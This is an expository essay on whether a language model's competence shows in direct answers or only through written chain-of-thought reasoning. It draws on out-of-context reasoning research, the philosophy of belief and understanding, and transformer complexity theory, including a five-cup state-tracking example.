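# In-context reasoning and knowledge internalised in training: what each shows about a language model's competence

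## What it means to know something from training and to reason it out in context

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. When it answers a question correctly, the answer may come from what it stored during training, from steps it writes out before answering, or from both. Researchers disagree about how much each of these shows about what a model understands.

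Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer from the research group Truthful AI, illustrates the difference by asking which writer won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. In his example, a model that is told to answer immediately replies "Camilo José Cela". Without that instruction, the model writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize in 1989, then gives the same answer. Both replies are correct, but only the longer one includes the year that links Swift to Cela.

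### Weights, context and the forward pass

A model stores what it retains between conversations in its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The *context* is the text the model can read while it answers, which includes the question, any documents that come with it, and everything the model has written so far. Its length is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), many leading models can read about 256,000 tokens or more. The paper also points out that an elaborate work of literature can fit in 16,000 to 50,000 tokens.

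A language model generates each token in a *forward pass*, which runs the context through a fixed stack of computations called layers. The new token is then added to the context for the next forward pass. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

*Written reasoning* is any intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and a *direct answer* is one given without such steps. Researchers usually call written reasoning "chain of thought", a phrase that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) brought into general use in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One problem in the paper asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a sample problem with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 less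 20 leaves 3, added 6, and answered 9.

The Swift question illustrates the mechanism. Once the model has begun a sentence about when Swift was born, the next forward passes need only her birth year. After "1989" has been written, the following passes need only the winner for that year. To answer directly, the model has to produce "Camilo" without first writing the year.

A model can also be given something new in two ways. *Fine-tuning* continues its training on a smaller set of texts, which changes its weights. *In-context learning* leaves the weights alone and puts the new information or examples into the context. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples in this way. The model still relies heavily on its weights. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes in-context learning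 as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training. For example, a handful of English sentences with their Chinese translations can show a model that already has both languages in its weights that its task is to translate, though they are too few to teach anyone Chinese.

### Four routes to a correct answer

A model can produce the name "Cela" in at least four ways, which differ in where the facts come from and where the model combines them.

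| Route | Source of the facts | Where they come together | In the Swift example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Weights | Nowhere, since the answer is already whole | A training text linked Cela to Swift's birth year, and the model reproduces the link |
| Silent combination | Weights | Inside the forward pass | The model gets from Swift to 1989 to Cela without writing the year |
| Written combination | Weights | In the context | The model writes "1989", reads it back and retrieves Cela |
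| Supplied premises | Context | In the context or inside the forward pass | The prompt contains Swift's birth date and a list of laureates |

A model's written steps alone do not show where its facts came from. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) sorts these steps into "stated" steps, which restate something in the input, and "inferred" steps, which derive something new from earlier steps. Suppose a prompt asks only who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The step "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" fits neither category, because the model recalled it from training. A model needs recalled steps like this to combine remembered facts in writing, but not when the prompt supplies the premises. The same paper notes that every inference in a chain can be sound and the answer still wrong, because the chain started from a false premise. For example, a model that misremembered Swift's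 birth year as 1990 would reason correctly from that year and answer Octavio Paz, the 1990 winner.

When the prompt supplies the premises, a test may require almost no knowledge from training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of tables listing every possible link in a chain of facts. When he repeated the tables and the problem in the prompt, the model joined two or three links without error and without writing out any steps. He remarks that the task had by then become string matching.

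A stored answer is harder to distinguish from one the model reaches by combining facts without writing out the steps, because both appear as just a name. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If that question was in its training data, the model could output "Austin" without having learned how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related. It would output the same word if it had gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

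To find out how a model reached its answer, a tester has to look inside the model or change something there. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did both with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built an approximate copy whose parts correspond to recognisable concepts, and in it they found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "Austin". Then, in the original model, they suppressed the internal representation of Texas and activated the one for California. The output changed to "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if the model was only reciting a memorised sentence about Dallas.

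They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so one answer can draw on both. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, but the cases don't show how common the mechanisms are.

A model may not have reached its answer by the steps shown in its reply. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they had found two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. A model may also have reasoned before giving a reply that shows no steps, since some models reason in text that the user does not see. Greenblatt could not switch this off in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong.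 He still allows a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

### Out-of-context reasoning

Evans applies the term *out-of-context reasoning* to cases in which a model arrives at a conclusion that takes "non-trivial reasoning", although the steps of that reasoning appear nowhere in its context. He contrasts it with in-context reasoning, where the intermediate steps do appear. (Usage varies, as he acknowledges. *Reason Popper-ly* counts any response that a model generates from its context with unchanged weights as in-context reasoning, which would take in the immediate reply about Cela.)

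Evans's definition requires the steps to be missing from the context but allows the premises to be there. In one of his examples, a model must evaluate the expression 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) with no working. Every number in the expression is in the prompt, but its value, −1,595,272, depends on three intermediate results that the model never writes.

The definition excludes plain recall, so anyone who applies it to a particular answer needs some reason to think the model did not simply recall that answer. "Often we do not know for sure," Evans writes. His remedy is to pick questions whose answers a model is very unlikely to have memorised, and he judges that the Swift question is probably one of them. That judgement may not hold for later models, because his primer now prints the question and its answer together on the open web, where developers may collect it as training text. Greenblatt,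 who uses questions of the same type, removed the data files from his public code and asked readers not to post them. A stricter safeguard is to train a model on invented facts, which no earlier text can have combined, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

Evans assumes that the unseen reasoning for the Swift question happens in the forward pass, but in other cases some of it may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent many separate examples. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to choose risky options in financial decisions, using examples that never mentioned risk. The model afterwards described itself as "risk-loving". It had not memorised that description, since no training text contained it, but it may not have worked it out from scratch when asked either. An answer can therefore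 be in the weights before anyone asks the question, even if it was never in the training texts. The phrase "stored answer" covers that case as well as rote copying.

### Three senses of applying a discovery

Suppose that chemists find an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic. A model might apply this discovery in three different senses.

In the simplest of them, the training texts report the finding and a user asks about something they do not mention, such as a bottle made from a blend of that plastic and another. The model has to apply a known result to new circumstances. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give an arithmetical example of the same requirement. A system that relied on a table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. A system that had learned a general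 procedure could be competent, even if its procedure looked nothing like a person's.

The finding might instead appear after the model's main training. A developer could paste the chemists' paper into the context, which would mostly test how well the model uses what it reads. Or the developer could fine-tune the model on the paper and then ask about the enzyme without including the paper in the context. Berglund and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the second method in *Taken out of context*, using fictional chatbots instead of chemistry. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, such as "Pangolin speaks German", and then checked whether a model prompted as Pangolin would reply in German. The models of that time failed until the training set also included paraphrases of the descriptions.

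Another possibility is that nobody has made the discovery yet. One paper in the training texts describes the chemical bond that the enzyme cuts, another reports that this bond holds the plastic together, and no text combines the two facts. The model would then have to draw a conclusion that its training texts imply but never state. The Swift question is the smallest example of this, provided that no training text paired the singer with the novelist. The evidence can also be spread across many more pieces of data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on scattered data points, each too weak to identify a hidden concept, and found that the models could identify the concept and use it in other tasks.

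A model might do one of these and not another. It could handle new cases of familiar findings very well and still never connect the paper on the bond with the paper on the plastic. We therefore have to ask separately for each sense whether a model needs written reasoning to apply a discovery, because the answers may differ.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from *performance*, the constrained use of that knowledge in real speech. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out the history of this distinction. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to comparisons between people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms without presupposing that a machine has knowledge in the human sense. In their definitions, performance is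 how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

A student who cheats can pass an examination without competence, and a well-prepared student may fail it from nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that success on a single test does not establish a capacity and failure does not prove its absence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if performance holds up across similar questions and small changes of wording. It calls a capability *latent* if prompting can bring it out and *absent* if the model would need more training. By these definitions, a model that reliably answers questions like the Swift one when it writes out the year, and never otherwise, has a latent capability.

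The way a test is set can hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, and these often showed a better command of grammar than the explicit answers did. Millière and Rathkopf treat the demand for a direct answer as a similar obstacle, comparing it to asking a student to solve a mathematics problem in her head when she could solve it at once with pen and paper.

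This comparison depends on which conditions count as suitable, and the definition of competence does not specify them. If the context may include any helpful text, a model with no chemistry in its weights could pass a chemistry examination by reading a textbook supplied with the questions, and few people would call it competent in chemistry. Blank paper supplies no chemistry, and written reasoning is similar as long as the facts in it come from the model's own weights. The difference between written combination and supplied premises is therefore very important here. Allowing a model only direct answers would be too strict, since human experts also work things out on paper and people still consider them competent.

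Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance suits AI models at all. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports that debate and suggests that, if the distinction is drawn, competence should mean the information in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance its behaviour when prompted. These definitions help more with grammar than with the Swift question. A model may give "Cela" a low probability straight after the question and a high one after the words "born in 1989". Both figures belong to the same set of probabilities, and the proposal gives no way to tell which of them measures what the model has learned about Nobel laureates.

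The disputed case is a model that has learned a field's findings in training, as tests can confirm, and applies them correctly to a new problem when it writes out its steps but fails when it must answer directly. This failure may show a gap in competence, because the model may store the findings separately and be unable to combine them until it has read them back. Or it may be only a limit on performance, and count against the model no more than being unable to do long division in one's head counts against a mathematician.

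## The view that understanding should show without written reasoning

A mechanic who understands engines can usually tell at once how changing one part will affect the others, without first writing out how an engine works. Some people expect the same of a language model. They think a model that has learned a field's findings but can apply them only by writing out its reasoning lacks competence, not just space to reason.

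In the enzyme example, the model read about the bond the enzyme cuts in one paper and the bond in the plastic in another. If it connected these facts during training, it should be able to say, without writing out its reasoning, that the enzyme might break down the plastic. If it says so only after writing out both facts, it had stored them separately and joined them in the context. Joining them there doesn't change the weights, so the facts are as separate as before in the next conversation.

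A model also can't make every connection through written reasoning. Before it can write down the two relevant facts, it has to pick them out of everything it has stored, and it does this inside its forward passes. A question that names both the enzyme and the plastic makes the choice easy. A chemist who reads about the enzyme may think of the plastic without being asked, and this is much of what people mean by grasping a field.

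### Patel's question

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist he was interviewing why models that had memorised "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge" had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure in it. *Dwarkesh’s Question*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the question and added that Patel had heard no good answers. The blogger had quipped in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but by 2025 found this less clear.

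AI developers have since credited their models with discoveries, so people now dispute the question's factual premise. Even in early 2025, the lack of discoveries counted against models' understanding only if they had had a chance to make connections and missed it. Riley Goodside doubted that they had had that chance, in a remark quoted on Willison's blog (2024). A model knows every work of Shakespeare but can't say which it read first, and Goodside concluded that in this sense it has not read at all. He wrote that to read is to think, and that a model has room for inspiration only when it is generating text.

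If he is right, the lack of discoveries shows how little connecting goes on during training, not what a model could connect when asked. Someone who agrees with Patel could answer that this concedes the point, because a person who reads with understanding makes connections while reading. But that comparison is hard to check, because nobody has memorised as much as a language model, so we don't know what such a person would notice.

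### Wentworth's bag of map pieces

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) tried to say what exactly language models seem to lack. He writes as someone trying out a sceptic's position, and he admits that he felt models lacked something before he could explain the feeling.

He imagines a bag of pictures that each show a small piece of a world map everyone has forgotten. A smart human-like mind would assemble the pictures into one big map. In the sceptic's view, a language model just has the bag. It can sometimes chain three or four pictures together to answer a question, but it can't answer one that depends on too many of them. It would never look at the whole map and propose continental drift, or notice if the pieces could not all fit together.

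A model with nothing but the bag could still answer every question that needs only two pieces, like the one about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize. Wentworth doesn't say whether the model chains the pieces together in writing or silently.

His other evidence comes from mathematics. He has often seen models define a symbol at the start of a proof and later assume something that contradicts the definition. He compares this to someone assembling pictures of a crystal into two orderly patches that don't line up where they meet. He thinks a human-like mind would rearrange everything until it was consistent, but the model "just forges ahead".

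From this he infers that models lack a unified mental model. Ideally, he begins a proof with an intuitive picture of why the claim is true and then translates it into mathematics. The parts of his proof agree because they come from the same picture. When the parts of a model's proof disagree, he takes that as "pretty strong evidence" that the model had no single picture to work from.

That is a fair inference about one proof, but a weaker one about a whole field. A mathematician who is still looking for a proof has no complete picture of it either, and she may understand the field very well. Wentworth says in a footnote that he too sometimes has to go back and forth between intuition and mathematics. The proofs are also written reasoning. The model contradicted the definition even though it was in the context, which is a real failure but is no evidence of what the model could have answered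 directly.

One reader of the post suggested keeping a running list of every symbol's definition in the prompt and having the model check its work against the list. This might repair the proofs, but a sceptic would reply that the consistency then comes from the list rather than from the model.

Wentworth concedes that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces, though he finds the rate of improvement "pretty painful". He counters, as devil's advocate and without much confidence, that people notice and fix inconsistencies as they go, without first needing a brain three times the size.

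### Tacit belief

Philosophers have long held that people have *tacit* beliefs, which are beliefs they have never thought about. Most of us believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although we have never considered the question. Daniel Dennett used this example in 1977, as the blog post *zebras dont wear overcoats* (2015) recounts, and critics of the idea that every belief needs its own mental representation still cite it.

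The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a similar example. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and she can't have stored all of these beliefs separately. One proposal, which the entry credits to Dennett, is that a person tacitly believes whatever she could swiftly derive from her explicit beliefs, even if she hasn't yet done so.

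This gives some support to the demand for direct answers. If a model stored the number of planets but needed a paragraph of working to conclude that there are fewer than eleven, we would wonder what it had learned. But swiftness is a matter of degree, as the entry points out, so the proposal doesn't sharply separate what someone tacitly believes from what she could merely work out. It also doesn't require the derivation to be silent, and writing "1989" on the way to an answer is quick too.

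Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the distinction between core beliefs and the ones people derive from them, saying it "has no empirical support" (quoted by Stephen Downes, a writer on education). This objection is weaker for models, because researchers who fine-tune a model on invented facts know exactly what the new texts stated. They still can't assume that the model stored those statements and nothing more.

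Whether anyone "sees at once" what a discovery changes may depend on how beliefs are stored. Some philosophers think our beliefs work like maps. If you move a mountain north on a map, you also change its distance from the coast and the route from it to the oasis. Others think beliefs work like sentences. If you change "15 km north of the river" to "20 km north of the river", no other sentence changes until someone works out the consequences.

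The expectation that understanding should show without reasoning fits the map theory much better than the sentence theory. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the map theory has trouble with people who hold inconsistent beliefs, unless each person has many maps and some way of relating them. The sentence theory easily explains the inconsistency, since these people haven't drawn all the inferences from their beliefs. So something like Wentworth's bag of pieces is also a serious theory of human belief.

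### Understanding as grasping connections

A person can know a fact and still not understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the cause produces the effect. Philosophers disagree about what she gains when she sees this.

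Alison Hills says that someone who understands why a claim is true gains "cognitive control" over the relationship between the claim and the reason for it. Her example is the claim that we should give to charity because we have a duty to help people in great need. Someone could accept this on another person's word and have only a dim sense of how the duty relates to giving, whereas someone who understands it can make a variety of inferences from that relationship. On this account, the person who understands must already have grasped the relationship, but only has to be able to make the further inferences.

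Stephen Grimm holds that what we understand is a structure whose parts depend on one another. He compares a grasp of this structure to a "mobile" map that lets a person anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. The person must therefore already grasp the dependencies, but can work out the effects of a particular change when it comes up. Of all these accounts, Grimm's is the closest to the idea of seeing what a new result changes.

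Catherine Elgin emphasises what people can do with their understanding, such as applying it to new cases and drawing new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before. A new inference is one a person has not yet drawn, so Elgin's account requires only that the person be able to make the connections.

Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig set a stricter standard for understanding. Both think it is fundamentally a matter of seeing how pieces of information relate to one another, as Grimm (2006) explains in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*. By that standard, someone who holds all the pieces but has not yet seen how they fit does not understand, even if she would see it after a minute's thought. Wentworth's bag of pictures clearly fails this test. But Zagzebski also ties understanding to an ability to articulate one's reasons, which a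 language model does by writing them out.

None of these accounts specifies how quickly or silently a person must draw the connections. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that what "seeing" or "grasping" involves is "usually left to the imagination". Under all these accounts, understanding takes more than unconnected facts, but it doesn't follow that a model which writes out its steps has only unconnected facts.

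Some philosophers doubt that understanding takes any special ability. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too, since you know a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed had it been another colour. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". If they are right, we should ask how many consequences a model can draw and how reliably, rather than look for a separate faculty it has or lacks.

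People who argue about whether models "understand" may also mean different things by the word. The forum post *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute* lists several possible meanings. One is that the weights contain a representation of the thing in question. Another is the ability to do the laborious, explicit reasoning that people fall back on when nothing else is good enough. Anyone who uses the word in that last sense would count good written reasoning as evidence of understanding.

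### What the view predicts

If understanding should show without written reasoning, a model that understands a field should directly and correctly answer questions about the facts it has stored and their simple consequences. Failures on the consequences should count against its understanding, but only if testers have confirmed that the model has stored the facts and a human expert would see the consequences without working them out. A long multiplication would be an unfair test because experts can't do it at a glance either, and so would any question that needs more computation than one forward pass allows.

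The Swift question is a doubtful test by this standard. Someone who knows both Swift's birth year and the list of laureates would probably still have to think of 1989 before getting to Cela. Also, Hills and Grimm are interested in connections that explain something, and Swift's birth doesn't explain the prize. The enzyme question is a better test, because the bond explains why the enzyme would work on the plastic.

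Grimm's idea of mobile maps suggests a harder test. Suppose chemists later find that the enzyme stops working below 60 degrees, and a model learns this in further training. If the model understands the chemistry, it should be able to answer without written reasoning that the enzyme won't clean up plastic in the sea, even if no training text about the enzyme mentioned the sea. If it has only learned another isolated fact, it may report the temperature limit correctly and still recommend the enzyme for cleaning the sea.

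Another test, proposed by a reader of Wentworth's post, is to shuffle together the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and ask a model to reconstruct both. This would show whether the model can assemble pieces into consistent wholes. But if the model could write out its reasoning while sorting the sentences, the result would provide little evidence about its ability to answer directly.

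### People also have partial maps

Many of the replies to Wentworth accept part of his description of models but question his description of people. One reader recalls someone who said that players of a video game should build a certain item "as soon as possible" and later posted a list of priorities with that item near the bottom. The same reader played another game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of his own assumptions contradicted each other. A different reader says that people keep many partial and sometimes contradictory maps that only appear unified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Frank Keil has found something similar in everyday knowledge. People often think they understand how pedalling moves a bicycle forward but are badly mistaken.

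Continental drift is a poor example for the sceptic. One reply points out that millions of people must have looked at fairly accurate world maps without proposing that the continents had moved, and that many of them must have known enough about volcanoes to take the idea further. People also bred animals selectively for centuries before Darwin and Wallace saw that selection could happen in the wild. Another reader remembers looking at a map as a child and wondering whether the continents had moved, before learning of the theory. So some people make the connection, but we don't usually say that everyone else fails to understand maps.

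A parent in the thread describes a three-year-old who understands individual facts about cities, countries and planes. After a five-hour flight, she asks whether they are close to her parent's work, which is an hour away by train. Her five-year-old sibling grasps all of this intuitively, but no amount of explaining helps the younger child, and the parent expects her to understand only when her brain has matured. The parent offers the story against Wentworth's suggestion that people can fix inconsistencies without growing a bigger brain. But the story also supports the sceptic's standard. Since the younger child can't connect what she knows, we would say that she doesn't yet understand distances.

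These replies make it hard to insist that understanding requires one consistent model of everything, since hardly anyone has one. Science doesn't require one either. *Understanding and The Facts* (Elgin, 2007) argues that scientists understand the world partly through idealised models that are, strictly speaking, false. A physicist can understand two problems using incompatible idealisations, as long as she knows which one she is using. But a language model that changes the meaning of a symbol halfway through a proof has made a mistake.

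The narrower claim about easy consequences still holds. The player with contradictory assumptions about his game still knows immediately that zebras don't wear overcoats. If a model can state each fact about the enzyme when asked, but gives a wrong direct answer where a chemist wouldn't hesitate, then something that works in the chemist does not work in the model. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the connection between the facts or only needs more steps than one forward pass allows.

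## The view that applying knowledge can require written reasoning

The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer because finding it would mean examining far too many positions. This is no reason to think that grandmasters don't understand the rules. Similarly, a language model may know every rule of a field and still have to write out steps to find what those rules imply in a particular case.

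### Knowing rules without knowing their consequences

Robert Audi (1994), in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A person has a *dispositional belief* if she has already formed the belief and keeps it in memory, as most people do with their mother's birthday. She has only a *disposition to believe* if she has never formed the belief but would do so if she considered the matter. For example, most people have never formed a belief about whether a grand piano would fit through their kitchen window, but would quickly form one if asked.

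A chemist can understand a paper on an enzyme and a paper on a plastic without ever having thought about them together. She doesn't yet believe that the enzyme would break down the plastic, even if the two papers together imply it. A model that connects two such facts only when it writes them out might be in a similar position.

The comparison depends on what counts as considering the matter. If someone asks the chemist directly whether the enzyme would work on the plastic and she gets it wrong, she probably lacked even the disposition. A model that gives a wrong direct answer has also read the question, so its defenders have to argue that one forward pass is too little to count as considering it. Audi drew his distinction for people, and it doesn't settle whether they are right.

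A related problem arises in the logic of knowledge. In the approach that Jaakko Hintikka began in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), a person knows whatever is true in every possible situation compatible with what she knows. Anything that follows logically from her knowledge is also true in all those situations, so she counts as knowing it too. Someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would then know everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved. No finite reasoner knows so much, and philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. Robert Stalnaker observed in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) that a logically omniscient agent would have no use for deductive reasoning.

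Every finite reasoner has to work out some consequences of what it knows. Someone who thinks a language model should be able to show understanding without written reasoning can accept this and still expect the model to draw the easy consequences immediately. Which consequences are easy for the model depends on what it can compute in one forward pass.

### What one forward pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. In a transformer, each layer processes every token in the context at the same time, and each position can gather information from the positions before it. But a layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A wider model can therefore do more computations in parallel, but the number it can do in sequence depends on how many layers it has.

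Writing gets around this limit because each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and each pass can build on what the model has written so far.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates, a line of work that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey. The important class of problems here is called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits can solve under three restrictions:

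- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, where a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.
- The longest path from input to output, called the circuit's depth, stays the same however long the input is.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in TC⁰. In the basic argument, they replace each operation inside a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and then stack these circuits. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole stack is too. They point out that this limit comes from doing so much of the work in parallel, the same design choice that makes transformers practical to train at massive scale.

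Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then asked what changes if the model may write t tokens before it answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

Here TIME(t) means the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) means the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens. If t may be any polynomial in n, both ends of the formula become P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so transformers with that much written reasoning can solve exactly those problems.

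The proof of the left side shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, which is too big to keep inside the model. The text serves as the machine's memory instead, with each token recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place, the model adds up all the moves so far, looks for the last time the machine was at that place, and reads what it wrote there.

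| Tokens written before answering | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | About 1,000 | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of memory states |
| Any polynomial in n | For example, 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

In this theory, as the second row shows, a model that writes only a few words on a long problem stays in the same class as one that answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal's own limit for about log n tokens was slightly looser, and later work tightened it to TC⁰.

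Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result in terms of circuits. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer can solve it by writing about T tokens. They wanted to explain why models improve when a prompt merely tells them to think step by step, or even when its sample reasoning contains mistakes. Neither gives the model new information about the task. They hypothesise that the written steps help by letting the model do more computation in sequence.

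They also trained transformers on four kinds of problem. One was adding numbers and taking the remainder after division, which a shallow model can do in parallel. A single layer was enough to tell whether a sum was odd or even. The other three, which theorists believe have to be done in sequence, included combining many rearrangements of a set of objects. On these, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

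### A ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row at places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at place 1. Let (1 2) mean swapping the cups at places 1 and 2. The swaps (1 2), (2 4) and (4 5) move the ball to place 2, then 4, then 5.

The game has one rule. If a swap names the ball's place, the ball moves to the other place named, and otherwise it stays where it is. A model that writes "2, 4, 5" applies this rule once per swap, and each time it needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap.

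A model that answers directly has to process the whole list of swaps in one forward pass. It could shorten the list by combining neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps together send the cup at place 1 to place 4, the cup at 2 to 1, and the cup at 4 to 2, so the model could treat them as a single rearrangement. Doing this for every neighbouring pair at the same time would halve the length of the list. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds of halving, and a million would take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

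Nobody has ruled out a cleverer method that needs only a fixed number of rounds, but a theorem David Barrington published in 1989 gives a reason to doubt that one exists. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) uses the theorem to study *state tracking*, which means reading a series of changes and working out the final state. The theorem implies that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other state-tracking task in this family can be converted into this one. A fixed-depth method for five objects would therefore give fixed-depth methods for all of them, and most theorists don't expect that to be possible.

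Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved the same for videos of five or more identical objects. Their theorem is about whether every object ends up where it started, but finding a single ball is just as hard, because five copies of a circuit that finds one ball, run in parallel with one for each starting place, would show where every cup went. With fewer cups there may be shortcuts. With two, for example, the ball moves at every swap, so the model only has to tell whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

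Playing this game correctly in writing is good evidence that a model knows the rule. Five cups allow ten different swaps, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of a hundred swaps, and no training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The model also has to be very reliable. If it applied the rule correctly 99% of the time, it would complete a hundred swaps without an error only about 37% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need to get about 999 swaps in a thousand right.

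Liu and Lee describe a model that had the relevant ability but didn't use it when it answered directly. Molmo2, a model that takes video as input, could trace an object's path through a video when prompted to do so. But when Liu and Lee asked where a card was at the end of a shuffle, it gave a short answer such as "Left" and did no better than chance. They then trained it on 300 short texts, without any video, to read its answer off the end of a made-up path. After this training, it got 91% of the questions right when it wrote out the path before answering.

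Writing doesn't help if the steps are wrong. In the same tests, Gemini 3 Pro often wrote a plausible list of swaps but had misperceived the video, and it answered correctly only 34% of the time with three objects to choose from. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, found a similar result mathematically in a much simpler setting. Their model refines its estimate of the hidden numbers in a linear equation by repeating an update it learned in training. If it had trained on a wide enough variety of problems, its error shrank with more steps, though with few examples in the context the error levelled off above zero. If its training had been too narrow, extra steps eventually increased the error. Written reasoning can't make up for a badly learned rule, which supports treating success with written reasoning as evidence of what a model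 has learned.

### What the theorems assume

The biggest assumption is that some unproved claims about complexity classes are true. Theorists know that

TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ P,

but they haven't proved that either class is smaller than the next. As far as anyone has shown, TC⁰ might equal P. In that case fixed-depth circuits could follow the five cups through any number of swaps, and the theoretical reason for thinking that the game requires written steps would disappear. Very few theorists expect this.

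One version of the result doesn't need these conjectures. Li and colleagues show that if the numbers inside the model have a fixed number of digits however long the input is, direct answers stay within AC⁰, a class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. Theorists have proved that such circuits can't track five cups. But a model with so few digits can't spread its attention evenly over a long input, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, so most work lets the number of digits grow slowly with the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves that the TC⁰ limit still holds at much greater precision, far beyond anything practical.

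The positive results also depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for imitating a Turing machine uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered way of rescaling the numbers between layers. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

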